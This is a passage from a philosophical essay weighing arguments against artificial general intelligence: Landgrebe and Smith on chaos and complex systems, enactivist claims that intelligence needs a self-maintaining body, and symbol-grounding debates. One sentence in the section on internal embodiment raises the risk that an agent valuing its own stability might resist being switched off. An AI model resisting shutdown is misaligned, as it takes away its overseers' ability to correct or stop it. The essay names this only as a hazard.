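Their best evidence is how badly people predict living things. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists have mapped all the connections between the worm's neurons, but Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) points out that nobody could yet model its behaviour.

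On the other hand, people model some chaotic systems well enough. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, gives the example of NASA, which has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid and deliberately hit another to change its course. Nobody can exactly solve the equations for several bodies pulling on one another, but approximations were good enough for both missions. Landgrebe and Smith define an adequate model by its purpose, so whether a model of the brain could be adequate depends on what it has to do.

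### Coping with a complex world

*In Our Own Image* (2024), the introduction to a journal issue on the book, says that, on this view, human intelligence develops from and for a complex world. This suggests two arguments, one about the world a machine would face and one about the brain it would imitate. The philosopher Jonathan Simon distinguishes them and rejects both.

According to the argument from coping, no computer can model the weather, markets or other people well enough to predict them reliably, yet people get by among them, so people must be doing something other than computing.

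Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, objects that "cope" could mean two things. If it means doing as well as someone with an accurate model of the weather, people do not cope. They pack both sun cream and an umbrella because they don't know which they will need, and they make similar misjudgements when they lose money on shares or vote for con men. If coping only means getting by with rules of thumb, people manage it, but a computer can follow rules of thumb too.

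Landgrebe and Smith reply that they did not make this argument in their book, though Simon had taken it mainly from an article they wrote in 2021. They agree that it is flawed and add that its first premise is false. But that premise, that computers cannot adequately model some complex systems, is the main claim of their book, so they presumably called it false by mistake.

They still insist that people deal with new situations in a way machines cannot. Their examples are looking after small children in a playground and answering a heckler with a joke. These are good tests for a machine, but describing them doesn't show that it must fail. A childminder cannot predict what four-year-olds will do next either. She manages by watching them, moving quickly and keeping the gate locked.

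### Copying a brain or building another mind

The argument from emulation is that if the brain is a complex system, no model can predict what it will do, so no computer can imitate it.

Simon replies that copying one particular system is different from making another of the same kind. Forecasters cannot predict exactly which houses a hurricane now at sea will hit, but they can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, perhaps nobody could build a program that would make every choice Simon would make, but an AGI would only have to be another intelligent thing.

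The distinction matters for people who hope to survive death by uploading their minds because they want a copy of one particular person. Simon thinks chaos may be a serious problem for them, though not a decisive one.

He also asks whether an artificial mind would have to be of the human kind. He draws a comparison with the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s. Its timing was too coarse to capture the small variations of a human drummer, but musicians still made music with it. Anyone who denies that the result was music has to show that those variations are necessary for music, and not only for sounding like a human drummer.

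Landgrebe and Smith's reply to Simon addresses a related point rather than the difference between a copy and another of the same kind. They had argued in their book that whatever runs on a computer is a process in a logic system, and so can model only a logic system. Simon thinks this confuses the machine doing the modelling with the thing it models. He mentions the Game of Life, in which a few simple rules switch squares on a grid on and off, but in general the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that such programs only mimic some of the output of complex systems, just as ChatGPT only mimics some of the output of a human mind.

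This reply would be enough if the question were whether a simulated storm is a storm, but for general intelligence the output matters a great deal. A program that produces a correct proof has proved the theorem, even if nothing in the computer resembles a mathematician's brain. Landgrebe and Smith can say that the program does not understand the proof, but that is a different objection that has little to do with thermodynamics.

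One could argue instead that a machine needs the seven features itself, even if it doesn't copy anyone's mind. Simon doubts this too, but he thinks digital systems may have some of the features. A neural network's connections keep changing during training. Training can also be non-ergodic, meaning that it gets stuck in one region of possible settings and never visits the rest. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a machine can evolve, because they think engineers must fix its range of possible states in advance.

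### Practical or logical impossibility

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), William Rapaport, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method could exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, since they say AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons.

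In the 1930s Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof supposes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction. Rapaport finds no comparable proof of impossibility in the book. The book argues that known methods fail, and that leading physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg did not expect a mathematical revolution that would change this. Rapaport replies that nobody in a Stone Age hunting party could have imagined calculus.

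Rapaport also thinks the book's standard for models is too strict. Every model leaves things out, including the ones in people's heads, and people act on those anyway. A balloonist can fly without tracking each atom of the gas. A self-driving car should have fewer serious accidents than human drivers, but no one needs a proof that it will have none. He compares the book's argument to the claim that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

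Landgrebe and Smith answer that they never required perfection. They say people have no idea how to imitate, "at any level of exactness", even a parrot that solves a new problem without trial and error. They argue that this limit comes from the "almost certainly biological" foundations of human mathematical skill and is not technical.

That answer weakens their claim considerably. If the limit lies in human biology, it concerns what people can work out, and Rapaport is right that their argument does not show a mathematical impossibility. A training procedure might still find a solution that no person could have written down.

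The argument then depends on its first step, that engineers need a predictive mathematical model before they can build something. Landgrebe and Smith themselves give counterexamples. Replying to other critics, they say that engineers have no mathematical model of how a tyre slows a vehicle by friction, and that a machine needs a testing scheme, but not necessarily a mathematical one. They also describe the design of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as "like alchemy", because engineers try different designs until one works. If engineers can build tyres and AlphaFold by trial and testing, the lack of a mathematical theory of intelligence does not rule out building an intelligent machine the same way.

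They also argue that nobody could collect enough examples to train a machine to converse, because after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy. But children learn to converse after hearing only a tiny fraction of those conversations. A machine, like any learner, has to generalise from a sample, and the number of possible conversations doesn't show that it can't.

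### A worked example of chaos

A simple equation called the logistic map shows how something can be impossible to predict and still easy to reproduce. It replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to each result. Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289.

To see why it is chaotic, write x as sin²θ. Then

4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ)

so each step doubles the angle, and doubles any error in the angle too. Suppose two runs start with values that differ by 10⁻¹⁰. After n steps the difference is roughly 2ⁿ × 10⁻¹⁰ for as long as it remains small. Since 2³³ is about 8.6 billion, the difference grows to order one in about 33 steps. After that, knowing where one run is tells you almost nothing about the other. Measuring the starting value ten times more accurately gains only three or four more steps.

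Over many steps, though, the two runs look alike. For almost every starting value, the angles spread evenly around the circle. The average of sin²θ over a circle is 1/2 and the average of sin⁴θ is 3/8. So the long-run average of x is 1/2, and its variance, which measures how widely the values spread, is 3/8 − (1/2)² = 1/8. An ordinary computer rounds its numbers and soon loses the exact path, but a long run will still typically give an average close to 1/2 and a variance close to 1/8.

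The program therefore cannot predict a particular run for long, but it can produce another run that is typical of the rule, which is a simple example of Simon's distinction. The logistic map also counts against the claim that any one of the seven features puts a system beyond modelling, because it is chaotic and fits into one line of code.

The brain could still differ in important ways from the logistic map, which has one variable and a known rule that never changes. The map is also ergodic, so its long-run averages are the same from almost any starting point, and Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain is not ergodic. Even in simple cases, rounding can spoil the result. For example, another chaotic rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole part. An ordinary computer running this rule reaches exactly 0 after about fifty or sixty steps and stays there, because each step discards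 one of the stored binary digits.

Getting the averages right is also not enough for intelligence. A program could write answers of a typical length in typical words without ever answering the question. The logistic map cannot show whether a computer can respond well to particular circumstances. Intelligent responses are often less sensitive to small differences than chaotic systems are, which may help. For example, two doctors may chat about different things on the way to the ward and still agree that the patient has broken a wrist.

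### Uses that nobody listed

Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman, a computer scientist and two biologists, give a related argument that does not depend on prediction. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), they start from affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent with goals. For example, a tired walker can use a tree stump as a seat, as in Dreyfus's garden example. The three think that general intelligence requires finding new affordances and that no algorithm can do this.

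An engine block is made to hold an engine's cylinders, but someone could also use it as a paperweight or crack a coconut on one of its corners. Roli and his colleagues argue that nobody could write a complete list of such uses, because there is no definite number of them and no rule for deriving one from another. Knowing that the block holds down paper doesn't tell you that it opens coconuts. They say an algorithm works only with possibilities its designers defined in advance, so it cannot find a use outside them. They think organisms can, partly because organisms maintain themselves and so have goals of their own.

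Roli and his colleagues are probably right that nobody can list all the uses of an engine block, but a program does not need the list to find a use. A chess program does not store every possible game, and a writer can produce a new sentence without a list of all sentences. They could answer that chess moves follow from fixed rules and that uses do not. Yet whether a corner of the block will crack a coconut depends on the corner's hardness, its shape and how hard the coconut hits it. A program that knows enough about objects could try combinations of such properties, in a simulation or with a robot arm. The lack of a complete list does not rule this out. To do that, they would have to show that some uses depend on properties the program could neither represent nor learn to represent.

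*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested language models and people on more than 1,600 practical problems that called for unusual uses of everyday objects. The problems were hard for both. People did well in familiar situations but struggled where they lacked specialist knowledge. The models attempted a wider range of problems but often proposed physically impossible solutions. So the models of that time could suggest unlisted uses but had trouble telling which would work. That may be a reason to give them more experience of objects, but it is not the failure that Roli and his colleagues' argument predicts.

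### Models that stop learning

A narrower objection applies to most AI systems in use in 2026. A language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after its developer releases it. Even if a thousand people correct the same mistake in one afternoon, their corrections don't change the weights that day.

The system around the weights does change. Each word the model produces becomes part of its input for the next, so the text so far, called the context, affects everything that follows. A user can explain the rules of an invented card game and then play it with the model without training it further. But the model won't have the rules in the next conversation unless someone supplies them again.

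Models can also fail to use facts in long contexts. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy, Dernoncourt and colleagues hid a fact in a long text and asked a question that shared few words with it, so the model had to infer the connection rather than match words. OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% on texts of 32,000 tokens (words and word fragments).

Developers can also give a model an external memory, such as notes that it writes and later reads back. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* (Suzgun, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on tasks including the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4o solved about 10% of the puzzles without notes. With notes, it found that a short computer program could solve them, saved the program and reused it, and its score rose to 99%.

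A record of this kind can last for years and makes a system more useful. It works best when what the system has learned can be put into words or code. A note that a customer dislikes phone calls is easy to use, but reading notes on how to play the violin isn't enough to learn to play it. The notes also help only if the system finds the right one when it needs it, which is a form of Dreyfus's relevance problem.

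Continual learning goes further by changing the weights as new experience arrives. Its main difficulty is that training a network on something new tends to make it worse at what it learned before. Lin, Zettlemoyer, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*. After ordinary training on new facts, a model's score on an older set of questions fell by 89%. When they updated only a small number of memory entries used heavily for the new facts, the model learned as much, but its score fell by 11%.

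Other researchers have let models help to train themselves. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari, Guo and colleagues had a model write study notes on a passage and then train on them. Without access to the passage, it then answered 47% of questions correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it trained on more passages, it did worse on the earlier ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues reduced this kind of forgetting by having a model that could see a worked example teach a copy of itself that could not. Their model learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the ones it already had.

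These experiments show that a digital computer can run a network whose weights keep changing, so computers don't require the fixed weights found in current products. They don't yet show that a model can learn as an employee does. The experiments used short sequences of tasks or limited sets of facts, and the researchers chose what the model should learn. A new employee spends months learning things like which colleagues answer emails and which official procedures people don't follow, and mostly has to decide for herself what is worth remembering.

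Developers also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from people on Twitter, and withdrew it within a day because users had taught it to post racist remarks. A company whose model learns from its users has to keep testing it, because the model keeps changing after it has been approved.

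## Does intelligence need a living body with needs of its own?

A system that kept learning would still need some way to tell what is worth learning. A new employee can tell because she wants to do well at work, partly because she has to pay for food and rent. Some biologists and philosophers trace all such concerns to the fact that a living thing dies if it stops looking after itself. In their view, things can matter only to such a being. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman relied on this idea when they said that organisms have goals of their own.

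If this is right, giving a computer wheels and cameras would not be enough. Nothing would be at stake for the machine, so no fact would matter more to it than any other, and it would still have the relevance problem that Dreyfus described.

### Staying alive as the source of what matters

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from other things because they produce themselves. They called this autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self" and "making". Their standard example is a single cell, in which chemical reactions make the cell's parts, including its membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. A car factory, by contrast, produces cars rather than its own parts.

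Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, use a later definition by Varela, in which an autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce components. These components keep regenerating the network that produced them and make the system a distinct unit in its surroundings.

The philosopher Hans Jonas connected purpose with the need to stay alive. An animal has to keep going in order to exist, so some events are good or bad for it whether or not anyone is watching. A torpedo with sensors and a motor can steer towards a ship, and an observer might say that it wants to hit the ship. Jonas disagreed because the torpedo exists whether or not it is running.

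Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced enactivism in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). Enactivists hold that a creature perceives and thinks by actively exploring its surroundings, as a shopper does when squeezing a peach to see if it is ripe. *The Embodied Mind* praised Rodney Brooks's insect-like robots as "a fully enactive approach to AI". Later enactivists made self-production central to the theory, a standard the robots do not meet.

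But self-production is all or nothing, so on this basis alone every state short of death would be equally good for a cell. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added a second condition, adaptivity. An adaptive organism registers that its state is moving towards the limit of what it can survive, and acts to reverse the trend before it gets there. For example, someone in a cold room puts on a jumper long before the cold could kill them. Enactivists call this sense-making, because warmth or food matters more or less to the organism depending on its state.

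The argument against ordinary machines then runs roughly as follows:

1. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps producing itself.
2. It can fail at this, so events can be good or bad for it.
3. If it can also detect and correct a dangerous trend, things around it can matter to it in different degrees.
4. An ordinary machine goes on existing whatever it does, so nothing matters to it.
5. A system to which nothing matters cannot think.

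Froese and Ziemke support the last step by following Thompson, who treats sense-making and cognition as the same thing. That makes the step true by definition, but it means a bacterium swimming towards sugar can count as thinking. A bacterium cannot read a contract, and Froese and Ziemke do not claim that their two conditions are enough for a mind like ours. An argument about general intelligence would have to show that doing tasks such as reading a contract well requires the kind of concern a bacterium has.

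### What Froese and Ziemke ask of a machine

Froese and Ziemke turn the two conditions into design principles for AI. First, the system must generate its own identity, meaning that its own activity makes it a distinct thing and keeps it distinct. Second, it must regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits it needs.

A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery runs low does something like what the second principle requires, although its makers chose the battery level at which it turns back. It fails the first principle completely, because it remains the same vacuum cleaner when its battery is flat and can be recharged a month later, whereas a mouse that runs out of energy dies.

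Froese and Ziemke apply the same test to an imaginary robot that has to keep moving on a table without falling off. Paul Bourgine and John Stewart had counted such a robot as cognitive because it uses what it senses to stay within its limits. Froese and Ziemke reply that an experimenter could add a rule that it must also stay on the left half of the table. The robot would then stop being cognitive whenever it crossed the middle, although the crossing would make no difference to the robot.

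Their first principle seems to rule out the usual ways of building robots. Engineers can't design the agent directly, and they can't breed it by artificial evolution, because they would still have to specify which entities to test and select. They would instead have to create conditions in which an agent forms itself. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had drawn a similar contrast between a watch, which someone assembles from finished parts, and a newt, which grows its parts from a single cell.

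In a late paper, Dreyfus called embodied AI a failure and said that success would require a detailed model of a body very much like ours. Froese and Ziemke thought a much simpler body might be enough if it met the right conditions, perhaps one made in a chemistry laboratory. They therefore don't claim that such a machine is impossible to build. They also say that the shortcomings they describe might not matter to an engineer, because their aim is to explain natural minds. Critics who use their paper to argue that AGI is impossible need substantial further argument.

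### Bodily signals and decisions

The neurologist Antonio Damasio gives a more specific account of how the living body might help people reason. The body has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and water within narrow ranges, and the brain constantly monitors them. In Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, bodily reactions learned from past outcomes mark an option as promising or dangerous, often before the person knows why. For example, someone about to sign a bad lease may feel uneasy before finding the clause that explains the feeling.

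Damasio based this partly on patients with damage to the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Some scored normally on intelligence tests but made disastrous decisions about money and work. One spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment.

These cases suggest that reasoning goes badly without some quick signal of what is worth considering. But the patients still had living bodies that needed food and could die. According to Damasio, they had lost the connection between bodily reactions and decisions. The cases support giving a machine such a signal, but they don't show that the signal has to come from something alive.

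### The moving-dot test

Damasio also co-authored a recent attempt to apply these ideas to AI. *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *Neuron* in April 2026) argues that language models that also handle images and other kinds of input need both external and internal embodiment. External embodiment is interaction with the physical world, and internal embodiment is the continuous monitoring and regulation of one's own internal state. Robotics research has mostly dealt with external embodiment.

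Its main illustration is a point-light display, a picture with about a dozen dots at the joints of a human body. People easily recognise a person in it, but an early version of Google's Gemini 2.0 identified it as a constellation. Other versions of Gemini recognised the body much better, but when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees, all three models they tried got it wrong, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

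*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate benchmark of 228 moving displays, in which six models had to choose the right action or intention from three options. For displays of a single person, the models averaged about 38%, compared with 33% for guessing. Human viewers scored 93%, but only two were tested.

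The models of 2025 were clearly bad at this, but it is much less clear that they failed because they lacked internal embodiment. Each model received eight consecutive frames, which would cover about a quarter of a second at 30 frames a second. Kadambi and colleagues themselves list sparse sampling of frames among the likely causes, along with poor integration of different kinds of input and the lack of a built-in model of the skeleton, which a program could have without having bodily needs.

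Gemini's improvement between versions also counts against the internal explanation, since none of those versions had a body to regulate. Kadambi and colleagues expect better training and designs to overcome failures of this kind. If that happens, the failures with the dots will have come from a gap in the models' visual skills that engineers could close without giving the models needs.

UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, the university's announcement of the paper, attributes human success to a lifetime of bodily experience. It also says that newborns can recognise the figures. Newborns have living bodies and have moved in the womb, but they lack a lifetime of experience. A better test of internal embodiment would compare two models with the same training, one with a regulated internal state and one without, to see whether the first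 did better.

The researchers propose building such states. A model might track its energy, heat stress or arousal, and these would change what it found rewarding. In one proposed benchmark, an agent has to interrupt its task to rest or look for food. UCLA Health also lists signals for uncertainty, processing load and confidence, and says they need not copy human biology. Kadambi and colleagues therefore see the lack of internal embodiment as something engineers can fix rather than a permanent barrier.

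They also expect it to make AI safer, because a system whose mistakes harm its own internal state has a reason to avoid overconfidence. They point to simulated agents that helped one another only when the programmers linked their internal states, so that one agent's distress affected the other. But an agent that puts its own stability ahead of its task could also be dangerous, because it might resist being switched off.

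### Whether a built-in need counts

Giving a machine a variable to regulate is easy. Suppose a robot's battery charge is h per cent and its programmer wants it to stay near 80. The programmer can define its need as

D = (80 − h)²

and reward the robot by the amount that each action reduces D. Charging from 50 to 60 lowers D from 900 to 400, a reward of 500. Charging from 70 to 80 lowers it from 100 to 0, a reward of only 100. The same amount of electricity is worth five times as much to the emptier robot, much as a sandwich is worth more to someone who has missed lunch.

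Froese and Ziemke considered robots of this kind, including one with inputs for hunger and thirst. In their view, labelling an input "hunger" does not make it the robot's own hunger, because an assigned goal belongs to the person who assigned it. If the programmer changed the battery target from 80 to 5, the robot would work just as hard to keep its battery nearly flat.

One reply is that nobody chooses their own hunger either. Evolution gave it to us, much as training gives a model its goals. Enactivists can answer that a goal's origin doesn't matter. Froese and Ziemke say that one can tell whether a system is autopoietic from its present organisation, without knowing its history. On this view, an animal's hunger is its own because eating keeps the animal alive now. This is a good answer, but it is hard to reconcile with their demand that designers have no direct influence on the agent.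 If history doesn't matter, a cell that chemists assembled molecule by molecule would qualify once it began to maintain itself.

Some supporters of the original theory doubt that even real organisms have purposes in the enactivists' sense. *Living systems* argues that biologists should explain life by the same principles as any other natural phenomenon, and that the exchange between an organism and its environment does not justify talk of purposes. Froese and Ziemke admit that their link between metabolism and meaning does not follow by strict logic, and ask readers to judge it by the coherence of the whole theory.

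Even if a robot's goals are not its own, it isn't clear why that would make it less intelligent. In Dreyfus's example, the death of a jockey's mother may affect a race whether or not the person trying to predict the result has bet on it. Which facts are relevant depends on the goal, not on who holds it, so a program that picks horses for its owner has to find the same facts as a gambler who will go hungry if he loses.

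Survival is a demanding goal because many things affect it, and it may well have driven the evolution of intelligence. But other goals are demanding too. Running a hospital requires keeping track of staff, drugs, money and the weather. People also care about many things that do nothing for their survival, and a hunger striker acts directly against it. Varela allowed that nervous systems and even societies can maintain distinct identities, so an enactivist could say that such people are maintaining an identity other than that of their living body. But if human purposes can become so independent of metabolism, it is harder to see why purposes must originate in it.

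Enactivists also argue, more practically, that a self-producing system should cope better when things go wrong. A thermostat keeps a room warm but can't repair itself, whereas an organism also maintains the parts that do the regulating. Froese and Ziemke expect self-production to make a machine more robust and adaptivity to help it deal with new situations. Engineers can test these predictions because they concern what a machine can do. They don't show that robustness requires self-production, since a technician or a second program can also repair a machine. Froese and Ziemke noted in 2009 that the robotics they wanted to extend had not convincingly scaled up to the higher-level tasks of traditional AI.

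Some of the argument's appeal comes from a different question, whether a machine feels anything. Froese and Ziemke suggest that ordinary robots have no subjective experience, and UCLA Health's announcement says that models cannot know what thirst feels like. Both may be true, but as with Denning's violinist, a lack of feeling doesn't show that a machine is unskilled, since it might still diagnose dehydration without ever having felt thirst.

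### Knowing that one will die

*Contingent Intelligence* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, makes a related argument about the awareness of death. It draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger to argue that human choices matter because people know their time is limited. They have to set priorities, and they cannot undo some decisions. On this view, a system that could run indefinitely would lack this urgency, so it could not give things meaning as people do. The preprint also cites psychological research in which reminders of death changed people's behaviour and values.

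This is a stronger requirement than Jonas's, since a bacterium can die but presumably doesn't know it. The research on reminders of death is about what people value, and it doesn't show whether they would reason worse if they never thought about dying.

Machines also face limited time and irreversible choices without being mortal. A chess program plays against a clock, and an AI agent that deletes the only copy of a company's accounts cannot undo the deletion. The agent's designers can make it take such consequences into account.

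People can learn before they understand death. Most three-year-olds do not grasp that death is permanent, but they have already learned to talk, ask questions and negotiate with their parents.

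## Can a system understand words without sensing what they describe?

A three-year-old who asks for a banana has held, smelled and eaten bananas. The first LLMs learned the word from text alone, and many critics think such a system can use the word correctly without knowing what it means.

People disagree about whether a system has to sense things to understand words about them, and whether one that can't sense them will fall short of general intelligence. Hardly anyone denies that a machine can have senses of some kind. Engineers can plug a camera into a computer in minutes, and many recent models train on images as well as text.

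### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared trying to learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary to riding a merry-go-round. If you speak no Chinese, each word you look up is defined in characters you can't read, and looking those up only leads to more.

Stevan Harnad thought that learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary would be difficult for someone who already speaks another language, and impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they could draw on a first language and on their experience of the world. A program that only manipulates symbols has neither. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could mean something to the system itself, and not just to the people who read its output.

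Harnad built on a thought experiment by the American philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines sitting in a room and answering messages in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. Chinese speakers outside find his answers perfectly good, yet he doesn't understand a word. Since a computer also follows rules about the shapes of symbols, Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

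Searle thought that adding cameras and microphones would make no difference, because they would only send more symbols into the Chinese room, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. If he is right, a lack of senses can't be what stops a chatbot from understanding words, since a robot running a program would understand no more than the chatbot does.

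Harnad thought senses could solve the problem if a system developed its symbols from what it sensed. In his proposal, the system first keeps copies of what reaches its sensors, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. It can tell two horses apart by comparing these copies. It then learns, perhaps with a neural network, which features separate horses from donkeys and other things, and attaches the name "horse" to those features.

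After that, people can learn many other words from descriptions. Someone who knows horses and stripes can recognise a zebra at first sight after hearing that it looks like a horse with stripes. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) examines how many words a reader must already know before a dictionary can teach her the rest. Suppose a dictionary defines "big" as "large" and "large" as "big". She can learn either word from these definitions only if she already knows the other. If the dictionary defines every word it uses, she can work out all of them as long as she already knows at least one word in each circle of definitions.

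Even on Harnad's account, a system may need to sense only some of the things it talks about. A dictionary is also a poor comparison for the text that LLMs learn from, which includes recipes, repair manuals and witness statements as well as definitions. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad says that nobody can honestly claim to be unsurprised by what ChatGPT can do without direct sensorimotor grounding. He suggests that language at this scale contains regularities that help make up for the missing grounding.

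### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a related argument about language models. They imagine two English speakers who live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it becomes good at predicting what each person will say next. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of them, pretending to be the other.

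Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker wants to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They argue that a system that learns only from words, which they call "form", cannot work out what they mean, even in principle.

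The story combines a prediction about behaviour with a claim about meaning. The prediction held for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, which gave useless answers when Bender and Koller asked it for help with the bear. But the octopus has read only two people's messages. If the cable had also carried every survival guide in print, the octopus might have suggested something sensible to do with the sticks. Bender and Koller could still say that it didn't know what a stick was, but we could no longer use that claim to predict what the octopus would fail to do.

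*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) avoids the word "understanding" to prevent verbal disputes. Critics who say that LLMs don't understand may mean that models can't learn meaning from text, that nothing connects a model's words to things, or that models don't intend to communicate. A model could have one of these faults without the others, and it isn't obvious which would stop it from doing a given task.

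### Five levels of experience

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020), in *Experience Grounds Language*, turned the complaint into a plan for research. They arranged the experience a system could learn from in five levels, which they called world scopes:

1. a limited collection of text that researchers have put together
2. text from the whole internet
3. images, sound and other perception
4. a body, which lets the system act and find out what happens
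5. other people, with whom it has to cooperate

Most work on language in 2020 was at the second level. Bisk and colleagues argued that nobody can learn language from the radio, from television or alone, so researchers would have to move to higher levels. They accepted that the body could be virtual, as Ma and Narayanan (2026) note in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*.

Developers have since partly built these levels. Many models now train on images, software agents act and receive the results, and human trainers indicate which answers they prefer. The levels were proposed as things to build, so they don't support the irreproducibility claim. They do suggest testing whether each level adds abilities that more text would not have supplied.

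### How training could tie a model to the world

Some philosophers think that a word gets much of its meaning from its relations to other words, a view known as conceptual role semantics. For example, someone who knows what "dog" means can infer that a dog is an animal. On this view, a model that draws the right inferences from a word has at least part of its meaning. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that LLMs already understand language in an elementary sense, partly because large amounts of text somehow mirror the world.

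Relations between words alone do not seem to settle what the words refer to. Similarly, a map without names can show how a country's towns lie relative to one another without showing which country it is. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) try to explain what else is needed. The title refers to the lists of numbers, or vectors, that neural networks use where older programs used symbols. Mollo and Millière distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that the central one is reference, the connection that makes an internal state about one thing rather than another.

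On Mollo and Millière's account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process kept it for that reason. Smoke carries information about fire but doesn't refer to it, because nothing selected smoke for that purpose. Evolution can do the selecting in animals, and Mollo and Millière argue that training can do it in a model.

If people rate a model's answers and prefer true ones, training strengthens the internal states that help the model give true answers. If one of these states helps it say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, the state is about Canberra, because training kept it for tracking a fact about Canberra. The raters' knowledge connects the model to the city, even though the model cannot see it. Mollo and Millière conclude that a system can achieve reference without images or a body, and that having images or a body does not guarantee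 reference.

Some evidence supports the first of their two conditions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-like model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They trained it only on lists of moves, but could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered that activity, the model's predictions changed. Gurnee and Tegmark found similar internal traces of places and dates in Llama-2, a family of models that Meta released in 2023.

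Freire and colleagues warn that a model may not use the information that researchers decode from it. The Othello experiment largely answers this concern, at least for Othello. The group also points out that a match between internal states and the world doesn't prove that the states represent the world, which is why Mollo and Millière need their second condition.

The second condition depends on what the raters reward. Raters can check which city is the capital of Australia, but on a difficult medical question they may prefer a confident wrong answer, and training will then favor answers that sound right. If Mollo and Millière are correct, a text-only model could be well grounded on some subjects and badly grounded on others.

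### Thinking without any senses

The philosopher David Chalmers asks a more general question in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023). He argues that there could in principle be "pure thinkers", beings that can think but cannot sense. In the Middle Ages, the Persian philosopher Avicenna imagined a man who comes into existence floating in a void, with no sensations, and held that the man would still know that he existed. A pure thinker might also do mathematics, since proving that there is no largest prime number doesn't require seeing or touching anything.

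Chalmers accepts that a being without senses would be seriously limited in what it could think about. It presumably couldn't think of red the way sighted people do. He argues only that LLMs' lack of senses doesn't show that they don't think, not that they do.

One possible pure thinker is enough for that purpose, and a mathematical one seems possible. We can learn little about AGI from it, because AGI would also need abilities outside mathematics, such as calming an angry customer. But an LLM has much more to work with than Avicenna's floating man, since it has read billions of sentences by people who can see, hear and touch. Nobody can tell from first principles how far those sentences make up for the missing senses.

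### Ma and Narayanan's argument

Ma and Narayanan accept that intelligence needs grounding and deny that it needs a body. In outline:

1. An agent is intelligent if it has motivation, can predict what it will perceive, understands causes and learns from experience.
2. Motivation, understanding causes and learning from experience all require grounding, though prediction does not.
3. None of the four requires a body.
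4. So intelligence requires grounding but not embodiment.

They define grounding as giving symbols consistent meanings based on things outside the symbols. Motivation requires grounding because an agent has to prefer some states to others, and symbols alone have no order of preference. Human ratings of a chatbot's answers can provide that order. To learn about causes, an agent has to act and observe the results, but it can do this in software. They treat survival, which enactivists regard as the source of purpose, as simply a difficult goal that takes a long time to pursue.

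Their example is a language model that browses the internet, writes its own tools and tries to earn a set sum of money by a deadline. It might sell code fixes or small programs and compare how much each earns. A person helps by transferring money and getting it past checks designed to block bots, but the agent must come up with all the ideas.

#### The definition of intelligence

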